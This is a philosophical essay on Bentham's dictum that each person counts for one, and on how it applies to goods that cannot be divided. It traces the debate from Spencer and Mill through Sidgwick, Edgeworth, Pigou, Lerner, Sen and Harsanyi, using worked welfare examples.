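# Counting each person for one when the good cannot be divided

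## The principle of counting each person for one, and the goods that cannot be divided

Utilitarianism is the family of moral theories on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, or welfare, across everyone it affects. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), an English legal reformer, founded the school, and John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) became its best-known defender. Mill credited Bentham with a rule for counting people, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", which philosophers call Bentham's dictum. The rule seems easy to follow when a good can be divided, as with ten loaves for ten people. But much of what people care about cannot be divided. A donor's kidney goes to one patient or to another, a nation flies one flag, and nobody can hand over half the pleasure of having climbed a mountain. If each person counts for one, what does each person get in such cases?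 Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher and sociologist, raised a version of this question in 1879, arguing that no one can distribute happiness at all.

### Where the words come from

The dictum appears in the fifth chapter of Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861), on justice, as a comment on Bentham's principle of utility. Bentham defined that principle in 1789 as approving or disapproving of every action according to its tendency to increase or diminish the happiness of those it concerns (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*). Mill called the principle "a mere form of words without rational signification" unless one person's happiness counts for exactly as much as another's. The two amounts of happiness must be equal in degree, and allowance must be made for differences in kind, since he thought some pleasures better in quality than others. With those conditions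 met, he wrote, the dictum could stand under the principle of utility "as an explanatory commentary".

Bentham seems never to have written the sentence that Mill put in quotation marks. *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (1990) lists several similar passages from his works but no exact match. The closest is in the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, Bentham's treatise on proof in court: "every individual in the country tells for one; no individual for more than one", where "tells" means "counts", as in a bank teller. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, takes the reference from the philosopher Gerald Postema. Guidi's history of the idea, *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, points out that the young Mill had edited the *Rationale* under Bentham's guidance. The most likely explanation is that Mill misremembered a line he had edited decades earlier.

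The idea is older than either wording. In 1789 Bentham drafted an essay in French whose first axiom gives everyone an equal right to all the happiness of which his nature is capable. He disliked talk of natural rights and at once restated the axiom without it, by imagining a superior being who is kind and has no favourites. Such a being would take the same pleasure in adding to one person's happiness as in adding equally to another's, and would value a larger happiness more, in proportion to its size. Guidi finds two conditions in this passage. One is anonymity, which means that it makes no difference whose happiness it is. The other is what he calls equiproportionality, which means that twice the happiness carries twice the weight. Counting each person for one therefore allows one person's claim to be larger than another's.

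### Spencer's charge and Mill's footnote

In *Social Statics* (1851), Spencer tried to show that utilitarians had borrowed their principle from somewhere else. He imagined a conversation between a patrician and a plebeian who believes in the greatest happiness. The patrician asks the plebeian to suppose that the people number a hundred and the patricians ninety-nine, that the two sides want opposite things, and that every individual would gain the same amount from getting his way. The plebeian agrees that the hundred should prevail. The patrician replies that this assumes the happiness of a member of one party is as important as that of a member of the other, so the doctrine comes down to the claim that "all men have equal claims to happiness". He asks who told the plebeian that, and the plebeian, after some evasion, admits that he simply feels it.

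That last answer was damaging because Bentham had mocked philosophers who believed in a "moral sense", an inner faculty for perceiving right and wrong. Spencer concluded that Bentham's followers had no other basis for their principle. Later in the book he stated the hidden premise more strongly, as an equal *right* to happiness. Spencer had not read Bentham. Late in life he recalled, in a passage reprinted in Liberty Matters' *Did Herbert Spencer Misrepresent Benthamite Utilitarianism?* (2014), that at the time he knew only that Bentham had promulgated the greatest happiness principle. He also could not have known that Bentham had once used almost the same phrase about equal rights, because the French essay was still in manuscript.

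In a footnote to the paragraph on the dictum, Mill answered that utilitarians suppose only that "equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable", whether one person feels them or several do. He held that this is the principle of utility itself rather than a premise behind it, since for a utilitarian "happiness" and "desirable" mean the same thing. If there is any prior premise, he added, it is only that arithmetic applies to happiness as it does to every other measurable quantity.

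Mill has the stronger argument on Spencer's own example. The ninety-nine lose everything that was at stake for them, but no utilitarian would say that anyone had violated their rights. Their gains were counted in full and fell one short of the other side's. The plebeian had conceded only that everyone's gains count equally, which is much less than a right to happiness.

The footnote doesn't answer the patrician's question, though. We can use arithmetic to add quantities only after deciding what goes into the sum. An aristocrat who counted every patrician pleasure double could add just as correctly as Mill. Weighing people alike is a moral commitment, and calling it part of the meaning of "utility" is not an argument for it.

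The dispute ended amicably. Spencer wrote to Mill to protest that he was not an opponent of utilitarianism. He too regarded happiness as the ultimate end of morality, but thought that one must deduce from the laws of life which kinds of action necessarily produce it. Mill summarised the letter in the 1863 printing and said that he dissented only from the word "necessarily". Liberty Matters' *It's All There in Social Statics* (2014) compares the printings and shows a second change. In 1861 Mill wrote that Spencer denied that utility could be the foundation of right. From 1863 he wrote that Spencer denied it could be a sufficient *guide* to right. The revised wording is closer to the 1879 complaint that the dictum gives too little guidance.

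### Equal weight and equal shares

Some of the trouble comes from the verb "count". *The Proof of Utility and Equity in Mill's Utilitarianism* (1973) quotes J. B. Schneewind, an editor of Mill's ethical writings, who distinguished two senses of the dictum. It may be an instruction to calculate with everyone's happiness at its actual amount and nobody's at more. Or it may be an instruction about distributing, which Schneewind paraphrased as "Spread it around in equal shares". He thought Mill was entitled only to the first sense.

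Equal consideration means giving the same weight to equal amounts of welfare, whoever's welfare it is. Equal shares of means is a different principle, on which each person gets the same amount of the things used to pursue welfare. Suppose Ann has a broken wrist, Ben has a headache, and there are four painkillers between them. Each tablet removes one unit of pain, and Ann has three units and Ben one. With equal shares, they get two tablets each, so Ann is left with one unit of pain and Ben's second tablet does nothing. Under equal consideration, Ann gets three tablets and Ben gets one, which removes all four units.

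In the sentence after the dictum, Mill wrote that everyone's equal claim to happiness involves "an equal claim to all the means of happiness", subject to limits set by the general interest and the unavoidable conditions of human life. Henry Sidgwick, who gave classical utilitarianism its most systematic statement in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), was more careful. On his account, the dictum makes the ultimate end precise but does not directly prescribe how anyone should act, so a utilitarian may distribute help unequally wherever that yields more happiness. But Sidgwick also used the dictum to break ties. When two distributions contain the same total happiness, maximising happiness gives no reason to prefer either, and he thought most utilitarians then favoured equality, citing Bentham's formula. Used this way, the dictum adds something to the principle of utility, which Mill had denied.

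### How a good can fail to divide

Bentham himself faced the problem of indivisibility, though with burdens rather than benefits. In a passage from the *Rationale of Reward*, quoted by Ben-David in *Security, Equality, Impartiality, and Bentham’s Dictum* (2012), the public needs some service, and each citizen can fairly ask why it should fall on him and not on his neighbour. With "one man's interest weighing neither more nor less than another's", there is no reason to choose either, and the work goes undone. Bentham proposed dividing the burden equally, but he admitted that many burdens cannot be divided and that people sometimes draw lots and give the whole of an office to the loser. He observed that a lottery prevents the injustice of picking someone by design, but the loser suffers just as much. Ben-David takes the passage as evidence that Bentham meant the dictum as a statement of the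 limits of utility. That reading is hard to reconcile with the end of the passage, where Bentham denies that the fault lies in the principle and compares the charge to blaming book-keeping because a clerk may leave out entries.

A non-distributable good is one that nobody can split into portions for different people to hold. A good might be non-distributable for at least three reasons, and what is left to decide depends on which reason applies.

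Some goods are non-transferable, meaning they cannot pass from one person to another. A runner's pleasure in finishing her first marathon is an example. Friends can give her shoes, a training plan and a free Sunday, but they cannot give her the pleasure itself. Anyone who wants to equalise such pleasures can work only on the means to them.

People can transfer an indivisible good, such as a kidney, only whole, and when one person has it, another goes without. Giving each of two patients half a kidney would help neither. People can still share out the chances of getting an indivisible good, and they can take turns with one that lasts, such as a holiday cottage.

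Nobody has to go without a public good, because many people can enjoy it at once without using it up, and it is hard to exclude anyone. A street lamp lights the road for every villager who walks there, so in one sense each gets the whole lamp. But it may be worth a great deal to a nurse on night shifts and nothing to a neighbour who is blind. The village also has to decide whether to buy the lamp, where to put it and who pays.

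One purchase can raise several of these difficulties at once. A footbridge is a public good for those who cross it, a council cannot usefully build half of one, and paying for it may leave nothing for the library.

Philosophers still disagree about whether there is a fourth kind, the irreducibly social good. Some say that certain goods, such as a living language, exist only in shared practices, and that the value of such a good is not a sum of benefits to individuals. Others reply that whatever value a language has must show up in the lives of the people who speak it, read it or care about it, in which case it is a public good with an unusually large number of contributors.

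### The dictum as a formula

Economists have a compact notation for all this. A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's welfare levels into one ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives the general form, which goes back to the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, as W(U1(x), …, Un(x)), where x is a state of society and Ui(x) is the welfare of person i in that state. The utilitarian version is a sum:

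W = w1u1 + w2u2 + … + wnun

Each u is one person's welfare, and each w is the weight given to it. On Mill's reading, the dictum sets all the weights equal, say at 1. In Spencer's example, if each winner gains one unit, W rises by 100 when the people get their way and by 99 when the patricians do. An aristocrat who gave every patrician a weight of 2 would calculate a rise of 198 if the patricians won and 100 if the people did.

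Giving people equal weight does not guarantee them equal welfare. If one outcome gives two people 10 and 2 and another gives them 5 and 5, the utilitarian sum ranks the first higher, by 12 to 10. Maximin, a different social welfare function, ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person, so it ranks the second higher. Both functions are anonymous, because swapping the two people's names changes neither ranking. Moving from equal counting to the utilitarian sum therefore requires a further argument, and the economist John Harsanyi later offered one in a theorem. Muñoz makes a parallel point about voting. He regards both majority rule and unanimity rule as treating voters as equals because both ignore who holds which preference, although one changed vote can break a tie under majority rule and need not do so under unanimity.

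Adding up welfare requires interpersonal comparison, the judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. The case of the four painkillers relied on such comparison, since it measured Ann's pain and Ben's in the same units. Bentham doubted that anyone could do this accurately for particular people ("Difference of character is inscrutable"). He proposed that legislators assume that everyone has an equal capacity for happiness, because he thought this general assumption was the closest to the truth and the least inconvenient.

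In the 1930s economists such as John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor tried to avoid comparing one person's gain with another's. That left them with the Pareto principle, which ranks one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. Most public policies, however, hurt some people and help others, and the principle generally can't rank their outcomes, just as it can't settle which of two patients should get a kidney they both want. Adding further conditions creates other problems, as Kenneth Arrow showed in his impossibility theorem of 1951.

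Welfarism is the view that we should rank outcomes only by how well off each person is in them. Suppose a hospital could choose a patient by fair draw or by taking a bribe, and that the same patient recovers and each person's welfare is the same either way. A welfarist has to rank the two outcomes as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the view into two conditions. The first is that two alternatives are equally good if every individual is indifferent between them. The second is that the ranking of any two alternatives depends only on people's welfare levels in those two. Bentham's theory satisfies both, with happiness as the measure of welfare. Anyone who believes in irreducibly social goods has to reject welfarism, because they hold that the death of a language can be a loss beyond any fall in the welfare of the people it affects.

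## Happiness and income

Spencer's 1879 objection to the dictum is part of a longer argument about selfishness and self-sacrifice. In *The Data of Ethics*, he argued that neither "Live for self" nor "Live for others" can serve as a complete rule of life. He treated the greatest happiness principle as a version of living for others, because someone who aims at the happiness of a whole community has to treat his own happiness as a tiny part of the total, so he works almost entirely for other people.

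He quoted Mill's sentences endorsing the dictum and asked whom the principle guides. If it guides only governments, people need another standard for most of what they do. To be the standard of ethics, it has to work for both public policy and private life. He discussed public policy first, and the argument about distribution is part of that discussion.

A utilitarian can deny that the principle must direct every private decision. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick pointed out that the end by which we judge actions need not be the end people consciously pursue. If people produce more happiness by often acting from other motives, a utilitarian should prefer those motives. Sidgwick added that each person usually knows his own needs best, and that most people work hardest for themselves. Spencer ended his chapter with a similar conclusion, that general happiness comes mainly from individuals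 adequately pursuing their own. He and Sidgwick disagreed more about what the dictum means than about how people should live.

### What there is to share out

When Spencer tried to read the dictum as a rule for governments, he wrote that "there arises the idea of distribution", which requires recipients and something for them to receive. He first asked whether each recipient gets the same share, whatever his character and conduct: "Shall he if criminal have as much as if virtuous?" If so, utilitarians have to show that treating good and bad alike is beneficial. If not, someone has to adjust the shares to what people deserve, but the dictum provides no method for doing this, and "the formula disappears".

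Giving everyone's welfare equal weight is compatible with treating people very unequally. A judge who does so can still send a burglar to prison, because the burglar's suffering counts in full, but so does the suffering of the households he would otherwise rob. In a passage on security that Guidi quotes, Bentham even included the pleasure an offender loses when a law stops him. The method for deciding how to treat people is to choose whatever leaves the most welfare in total.

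Spencer's own case of the industrious and the idle leads to the same conclusion. He imagined a group in which A does all the work while B, C and D take equal shares of the product, day after day, and he thought this would soon be fatal to them all. That is a prediction about everybody's happiness, and a utilitarian who believes it has reason enough to let A keep more. But a utilitarian has no reason to reward the virtuous when the reward will do nobody any further good. Anyone who thinks the virtuous deserve a reward even then has to justify it by something other than the dictum, and to that extent Spencer was right.

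Spencer then asked what the recipients are to receive. He argued that it can't be happiness itself, because happiness cannot be "cut up into parts and handed round", and in the chapter's closing summary he called it "indistributable". He was right that happiness can't be handed out, but he overlooked a second meaning of "distribution". Demographers describe the distribution of lifespans in a country, and say that one country's is more equal than another's, although nobody hands out years of life. Happiness can have a distribution in that sense, and a policy can change it.

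Spencer next considered dividing the concrete means to happiness equally, such as necessities, comforts and amusements. He thought this more defensible as an idea, but denied that equal shares would produce the greatest happiness. People differ in age, constitution, activity and taste, so identical goods would suit some of them badly. Equal purchasing power would fail too, because people differ in how much happiness they can get from what they buy.

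An example shows that he was right. A trustee has £100 to divide between two people, A and B. A's welfare from x pounds is 2√x, and B's welfare from y pounds is √y. The square roots express diminishing returns, meaning that each extra pound adds less welfare than the one before, and the 2 means that A gets twice as much welfare as B from any given sum. At £50 each, another pound would add about 0.14 to A's welfare and 0.07 to B's, so moving a pound from B to A raises the total. The total is highest when the last pound adds the same welfare for both, so 1/√x equals 1/(2√y) and A has four times as much money as B.

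| Pounds to A / to B | A's welfare | B's welfare | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 / 2 | 19.8 | 1.4 | 21.2 |
| 80 / 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| 20 / 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

Total happiness is greatest when the money is split 80/20. An equal split gives a smaller total, and the 20/80 split needed for equal welfare gives a much smaller one. "Counting each for one" therefore can't mean both equal money and the greatest total happiness.

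The trustee ranks 80/20 above 50/50, by 22.4 to 21.2, because he adds A's welfare to B's and gives each a weight of one. If he counted B's welfare three times over, 50/50 would score 35.4 and 80/20 only 31.3, and equal money would be the better choice. Spencer's proof that equal means fall short of the greatest total therefore already relies on the dictum in Mill's sense.

After ruling out happiness and the means to it, Spencer concluded that governments can distribute equally only the conditions under which people pursue happiness. Under these conditions, each person is to have as much liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for others, and to enjoy what his own efforts obtain within those limits. Spencer said that this is simply equity, and that Bentham's principle, when analysed, "transforms itself into the principle he slights".

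Spencer's argument works by elimination, so it fails if his list of candidates is incomplete, and the list omits equal weight in a comparison of outcomes. He also applied his test unevenly, because he rejected equal means on the ground that people differ in their ability to use them, but people differ just as much in their ability to use liberty. He believed that equal liberty would lead to the most happiness. If so, a utilitarian will support equal liberty for that reason, and happiness remains the standard.

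It's also unclear whether equal liberty is a share of anything. A pound that A holds is a pound that B lacks, and a trustee can move any amount between them. But a state can grant freedom of worship to ten million people with one law, and one person's freedom leaves no less for the others. A state can also grant it to some people and refuse it to the rest, so equality has a clear meaning, but it means the same rule for everyone rather than equal portions of a stock.

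Other liberties do compete, as when a drummer wants to practise at midnight and his neighbour wants to sleep. The law could let everyone drum at any hour, let everyone drum until ten, or ban drumming altogether, and each rule would treat the two men alike. Spencer's formula, as much liberty as is compatible with like liberty for others, seems to favour the first rule. But if undisturbed sleep is also a liberty, the formula no longer tells us which rule to choose. To choose, we have to ask how much the drumming and the sleep matter to the people affected, which is the kind of welfare comparison Spencer thought he had replaced.

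The other half of his idea of equity, that people should keep what their efforts obtain, is a rule about property. Two labourers may work equally hard and earn different amounts because one has a bad back. Perhaps each should keep what he earns, but that doesn't follow from giving them the same liberty.

### Pleasures that nobody can hand over

Later in the chapter Spencer extended the argument from governments to individuals. Utilitarians, he said, assume that one person can give up happiness and another can receive it. He described two limits on this. The first is that people have to keep the pleasures that go with eating, resting and staying well, because someone who gives up too much of these becomes ill and eventually dies. The second is that "the pleasures of achievement are not transferable". His examples include a boy who has won a game of marbles, an athlete, an inventor, a scientist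 who has discovered a truth and a poet who has expressed an emotion well. He thought that too little remained outside these two kinds of pleasure for anyone to speak of distributing happiness at large.

His facts are right, but the conclusion follows only if counting people equally requires transfers. Suppose a school can afford one hour of piano lessons a week and two children want it. One would practise every day and come to love playing, while the other would give up by Christmas. The school can't transfer the pleasure of playing well from one child to the other, but it can compare the two futures and count each child's gain at its actual size.

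The economist Francis Edgeworth, who wanted to put utilitarianism into mathematical form, dealt with a similar worry in *The Hedonical Calculus* a month after Spencer dated his preface. Alfred Barratt, a critic of utilitarianism, had written that the pleasures of affection and virtue hardly come from material means at all. Edgeworth conceded that this might be so, and that a good deal of happiness is beyond our control, including that of "the stellar populations". His reply, which also works against Spencer, was that this need not stop us from managing the part we can affect as well as possible.

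Spencer observed that when a person wants to do a task himself, doing it for him frustrates that desire. This still limits what a benefactor can do. A father who finishes his daughter's jigsaw gives her a finished jigsaw but takes away the pleasure of doing it. Where happiness comes from doing things oneself, other people can supply only materials, teaching and time, and no arrangement of these will guarantee equal satisfaction.

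### Comparing outcomes instead of handing things out

The best answer to this line of objection is Sidgwick's point that the dictum defines the goal and does not directly give the rules for reaching it. He made the point in a different dispute, with the Cambridge philosopher John Grote, who had complained that a strictly impartial utilitarian would have to ignore the special claims of family and friends. Sidgwick replied that people usually do most for the general happiness by attending to those claims.

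To apply the dictum on this reading, we list the outcomes open to us, estimate how well off each person would be in each, and add up the estimates for each outcome, giving everyone the same weight. None of these steps requires moving happiness from one person to another, so we could rank outcomes this way even if every pleasure were like that of winning a game of marbles, which the winner can't transfer to anyone else.

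If the dictum fixes only the weights, as this reply holds, it can't determine how much a government should tax or how a mother should divide her Saturday. Those answers depend on estimates of welfare, which the dictum doesn't provide and which are often poor. Spencer's complaint that the dictum gives too little guidance is fair against anyone who offers the dictum as a complete policy, but it doesn't show that equity is the only guidance left.

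Sidgwick also used the dictum to break ties between equal totals. Two totals would almost never be exactly equal, but he argued that because our measurements are rough, we'll often be unable to detect any difference between them, and then we need some principle for choosing. He thought "pure equality" was the only principle that needs no special justification, because it is reasonable to treat people alike when we see no reason to treat them differently.

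Sidgwick warned in a footnote that he meant the distribution of happiness, not of the means to it. If the same means would produce more happiness in B's hands than in A's, they should go to B, "whatever inequality in the distribution of the means of happiness this may involve". In the trustee's case, A is the one who gets more happiness from the same money, so this reasoning supports 80/20 over 50/50. Sidgwick's tie-breaker applies only when total happiness is equal, as it is at 98/2 and 50/50, where both totals are 21.2. If those were the only two options, maximising happiness would give the trustee no reason to prefer either, and the tie-breaker would favour 50/50 only because it leaves A and B much closer in happiness.

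Guidi argues that Sidgwick's extra principle is unnecessary. If everyone has the same capacity for happiness and returns diminish, only one division of the means gives the greatest total happiness, and in that division everyone is equally happy. Maximising happiness would then produce equality by itself, as Mill had supposed. This defence of Mill works for money, which a trustee can divide as finely as he likes, but fails for a good that cannot be divided. If two people would each gain ten units from the last seat on a coach, there are two best outcomes, both unequal, and the total gives no reason to choose between them.

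The weighting interpretation outlasted the belief that happiness is the only good. Hastings Rashdall, an Oxford philosopher and theologian, held that virtue, knowledge and pleasure are all good in themselves, and that virtue matters most. Skelton's *Ideal Utilitarianism* sets out the self-evident propositions on which Rashdall relied, one of which is that the good of one man has "equal intrinsic value with the like good of any one else". This is the dictum with "good" in place of "happiness". The word "like" allows a gain in virtue to count for more than a gain in mere pleasure, but whose gain it is makes no difference. Virtue can't be handed out in portions any more than happiness can, and Rashdall's axiom doesn't require it to be.

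He combined this axiom with another, that a larger good for society is worth more than a smaller one, and concluded that we should aim at the greatest total. Skelton observes that the argument is complete only if no other principle governs how we distribute the good. Someone could accept both axioms but add that fairness sometimes requires us to help the worse-off first. Giving people equal weight rules out favouritism, but we need a separate argument to show that only the total matters.

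Even Malcolm Guthrie, an early critic who wrote three volumes against Spencer's philosophy, did not make these points. In the last volume, *On Mr. Spencer's Data of Ethics* (1884), he accepted "bodily" the chapter containing the argument about the dictum, with reservations only about details. He did deny that ethics could grow out of biology alone, remarking that the longest-lived oyster is not the most moral of oysters, and he thought Spencer's ideal code for a perfected society useless as a guide to the present one.

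Guthrie endorsed the argument without examining it, so his agreement lends it little support. A few pages later he described the moral problem as how to secure to each person "his fair share of happy life", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that happiness can't be shared out at all. He also concluded that society owes its members assistance as well as protection from injury, which goes further than Spencer's equal liberty.

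### When equal weights lead to equal incomes

Utilitarians have often favoured a more equal distribution of income. Bentham explained why in a series of propositions he called axioms of mental pathology, meaning generalisations from experience about what causes pleasure and pain. As Guidi presents them, each portion of wealth brings some happiness, and the richer of two people is happier. But the richer person's advantage in happiness is smaller than his advantage in wealth, so the more nearly equal the shares, the greater the total happiness. Economists now call the third proposition diminishing marginal utility.

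The last step also requires assuming that people have the same capacity for happiness. If A and B have the same curve, √x and √y, equal shares of £100 produce a total happiness of 14.1, compared with 13.4 for an 80/20 split. Any pound moved from the richer person to the poorer adds more to the poorer person's happiness than it takes from the richer person's.

Bentham admitted that the assumption of equal capacity might be false of particular people. In Guidi's reconstruction, another of his reasons for making it was that he expected differences in people's sensitivity to particular kinds of pleasure to cancel out over a large population. This argument is reasonable for a legislator who sets taxes for millions, but much weaker for a trustee with two beneficiaries, whose differences are less likely to cancel out.

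Bentham was also cautious about taking money from people who already have it. The loser suffers disappointment as well as the loss, other owners become afraid of losing their property, and fear discourages work. He guessed that losing a quarter of one's fortune takes away more happiness than doubling it would add. This implies that gains in happiness diminish much faster than on the square-root curve, where losing a quarter lowers welfare by 13 per cent and doubling raises it by 41 per cent. For these reasons he ranked security of property above equality. He wanted a society in which fortunes ranged in many small steps from the poorest to the richest, with the richest still well above the poorest.

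Edgeworth assumed diminishing returns but not equal capacity for happiness. On his definition, one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if he gets more pleasure from any given amount of means and also more from any given addition to it. A has a greater capacity than B in this sense. Edgeworth then imagined handing out wealth in small increments. Everyone first receives enough to reach the zero-point of happiness, where life is neither pleasant nor painful. The next increment goes to someone in the most capable group, and the one after that to another member of the same group, since the first now has slightly less to gain. Once everyone in that group has so much that another increment would do more good in the next most capable group, that group starts to receive increments too. As a result, equally capable people have equal wealth, and more capable people have more.

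He allowed one exception. Extreme want is so painful, he thought, that no amount of refined pleasure for others could make up for it, so the best division approaches equality as the total to be shared shrinks. In a famine, even people of unequal capacity should get equal rations. In the trustee's example, by contrast, A's share stays at four-fifths however little money there is, because square roots add no special penalty for destitution.

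Edgeworth saw that he was still applying the dictum, provided that it counts units of pleasure rather than people. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), which Guidi quotes, he replaced "everybody" with "every just perceivable increment of pleasure", each of which was "to count for one". This is close to Mill's reading. A gets £80 because he turns money into more welfare than B does, and a unit of his welfare counts for no more than a unit of B's.

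The reasoning is sound, but the evidence for the premise was poor. Edgeworth did not measure anyone's capacity for pleasure. He took from Barratt the claim that beings higher in the scale of evolution have a greater capacity for it, and applied this claim to classes of human beings. He considered William Thompson's objection that such differences come from education, but replied that what was now known about heredity made it hard to maintain. As Guidi recounts, Edgeworth went on to argue that people below a certain level of capacity should have no children.

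He conceded that precise measurement would have to wait for a scientific "hedonimetry", and concluded that until then people should apply the principle of counting everyone for one "very cautiously". Bentham had instead treated capacities as equal because they could not be measured precisely.

Arthur Pigou, the Cambridge economist who founded welfare economics, took up the question in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912). Guidi's account shows that Pigou accepted Edgeworth's logic that inequality would be justified if the rich had greater capacities for happiness and this explained their incomes. But Pigou objected that nobody had shown existing inequalities to match differences in capacity, and that they looked more like the accidents of history and social conditions. Capacities are also not fixed at birth, since education can raise them. To those who said that improving people's surroundings does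 nothing for later generations, he answered that "environments, in short, as well as people, have children", meaning that one generation's ideas and inventions change the world in which the next grows up.

Suppose the trustee's B gets half as much from money as A because he left school at twelve, and that some years on an equal income would give him A's capacity. A 50/50 split would then yield a total of 28.3 a year, compared with the 22.4 that the trustee can get by favouring A now. A calculation that treats current capacities as permanent may therefore preserve the effects of past incomes. Pigou was not a thorough egalitarian, and he even accepted eugenic measures in extreme cases, but he showed how much of Edgeworth's conclusion depended on an assumption about heredity.

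### Dividing money without knowing who is who

Bentham and Edgeworth disagreed about what to do when nobody can measure people's capacities for satisfaction. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner offered a calculation that settles the question under certain conditions. He accepted that these capacities may differ and assumed only that we can't tell who has the greater capacity.

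In the trustee's case, one of two strangers is A and the other is B, and each is equally likely to be A. If the trustee gives £80 to the first stranger and £20 to the second, the sum is 22.4 if the first is A and 17.9 if he is B, an average of 20.1. If he gives them £50 each, the sum is 21.2 whichever of them is A. Compared with the equal split, the 80/20 split gains 1.1 when the guess is right and loses 3.3 when it is wrong, so the guess isn't worth making. The loss is larger because of diminishing returns, since a wrong guess takes money from A, to whom it matters most, when he has little left.

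This is a better argument for equal shares than Bentham's, because it doesn't depend on people being alike. It also addresses Edgeworth's plea for caution, because if capacities are unknown, caution favours equal incomes.

Milton Friedman, reviewing the book in 1947, objected that the conclusion would no longer hold once the ignorance ended. He imagined a discovery that a hundred Americans were vastly more efficient "pleasure machines" than everyone else, and asked whether Lerner would give them enormous incomes. Given his premises, Lerner would have to say yes, just as the trustee should return to 80/20 once he knows who is A. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must have another reason to favor equality, such as a concern for the worse-off person that goes beyond total happiness.

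Amartya Sen raised such a concern in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). He described a disabled person who, like B, gets half as much welfare as someone else from any given income. A utilitarian gives that person less money, which Sen thought plainly wrong. He proposed that someone who is worse off than another person at every level of income should get more income. In the trustee's case, this principle would rule out both 80/20 and 50/50. B would have to get more than half, though not necessarily the 80 that would make the two equally well off.

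Sen showed that Lerner's argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, but holds for a wide class of social welfare functions, provided that they treat people symmetrically and don't reward inequality of welfare. One such function is maximin, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person. A trustee who follows maximin and knows who is A chooses 20/80, which leaves both people at 8.9. If he doesn't know, giving £80 to one of them leaves the worse-off person at 4.5 or 8.9, depending on who got the money, for an average of 6.7. Equal shares guarantee the worse-off person 7.1. He therefore chooses 50/50, as a utilitarian would, even though the two would favour different people if they knew who was A.

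Sen also gave a version of the argument without probabilities. Some people doubt that ignorance justifies treating two possibilities as equally likely, since having no evidence differs from having evidence of even odds. The trustee can instead choose the division with the best worst case. The lowest possible sum of welfare is 17.9 at 80/20 and 21.2 at 50/50, and every unequal division has a lower worst case than the equal one. This argument has more force for people who want protection against the worst error than for those willing to take a risk for a higher total.

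Lerner's calculation depends on diminishing returns. Suppose instead that A's welfare is 2x and B's is y, so that each pound adds as much as the last. The expected sum is then 150 however the trustee divides the money. Equal shares still have the better worst case, with a sum of 150 compared with 120 for an 80/20 split, but they no longer raise the expected sum. If returns increase, as when money is useless until there's enough to start a business, the trustee would do better on average to give everything to one of the strangers at random than to split it.

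The trustee must also think each stranger equally likely to be A. If evidence makes him 75 per cent sure that the first stranger is A, he maximises the expected sum by giving that stranger about £66 and the other £34. Partial knowledge therefore justifies some inequality, though much less than certainty would. The trustee doesn't have to know who is A, but he does have to assume that the two people's welfare can be measured on the same scale, because otherwise the sum of 21.2 has no meaning.

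The argument also assumes that the total stays at £100 however it is divided. Spencer and Bentham both worried that equal shares would discourage work, and the example gives a rough estimate of how much that matters. If equal division reduced the total to £90, its expected sum would equal that of a blind 80/20 division of £100. Any greater loss would make the unequal division better, even for a trustee who did not know which stranger was A.

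Finally, the trustee must be able to divide the money however he likes. If it came as two vouchers, one for £60 and one for £40, which nobody could split or exchange, he would do best to give one to each stranger. The expected sum would be 21.1, slightly below the 21.2 from an equal split. If the £100 were replaced by a single indivisible object worth as much to its owner, it would give A 20 units of welfare or B 10. If the trustee knows who is A, he can still maximise total welfare by giving A the object. If he doesn't, the expected sum is 15 whichever stranger gets it, and he can't raise it by dividing the object. Tossing a coin would give the strangers equal chances, but the expected sum would still be 15.

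## One kidney for two patients

Suppose Ana and Ben both have kidney failure, and a single donated kidney would suit either. Each would gain ten years of life, neither has waited longer, and nobody else's life depends on the choice. The doctors can give the kidney to Ana, give it to Ben, or toss a coin. Tossing a coin would not raise the hospital's expected total, just as it did not raise the trustee's.

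If a year counts the same whoever lives it, giving the kidney to either Ana or Ben scores 10. Tossing a coin scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 10, which is also 10, so a hospital that cares only about the total has no reason to toss one. Sidgwick's tie-breaker, which favours the more equal of two distributions with the same total, doesn't give it a reason either, because one patient gets ten years and the other gets none whoever wins. Yet many people think that the doctors ought to toss a coin, and that choosing Ana without a toss would wrong Ben.

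### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Anyone who wants to add up people's welfare and reject the coin toss can appeal to a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. By then, economists in the tradition of Pareto had discredited the idea that we can sense how happy people are and add up the results. Bergson had proposed replacing it with a social welfare function whose form depended on each person's ethical judgment. Harsanyi argued that, under some modest assumptions about risk, the function must be a sum of individual utilities.

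He assumed that each person's preferences follow expected utility theory. This means that we can give every outcome a number for that person, his utility, so that he always prefers the gamble with the higher average number, weighting each outcome by its probability. He assumed that society's preferences, or those of an impartial official, follow the same theory. And he assumed the Pareto principle, for gambles as well as for certain outcomes: if everyone prefers one gamble, so does society, and if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is too. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

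W = a1U1 + a2U2 + … + anUn

The kidney case shows roughly why. By the Pareto principle, two gambles that give everyone the same expected utility must rank equally, so society's score for a gamble can depend only on those expected utilities. Giving the kidney to Ana yields the pair (10, 0), giving it to Ben yields (0, 10), and flipping a coin yields (5, 5). Because society also follows expected utility theory, its score for the coin flip must be the average of its scores for the two outcomes. The only functions that average this way for every possible gamble are those that add up everyone's expected utilities, each multiplied by a fixed number, and possibly add a constant.

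Maximin, which ranks options by how the worst-off person fares, breaks a different assumption depending on how we apply it. If we apply it to expected years, the coin scores 5 and its two outcomes score 0 each, so the coin's score is not the average of theirs. If we apply it to final outcomes, the coin scores 0 and ranks below a treatment that gives each patient one year for certain. Both patients would rather have the coin, with its five expected years, so this version violates the Pareto principle.

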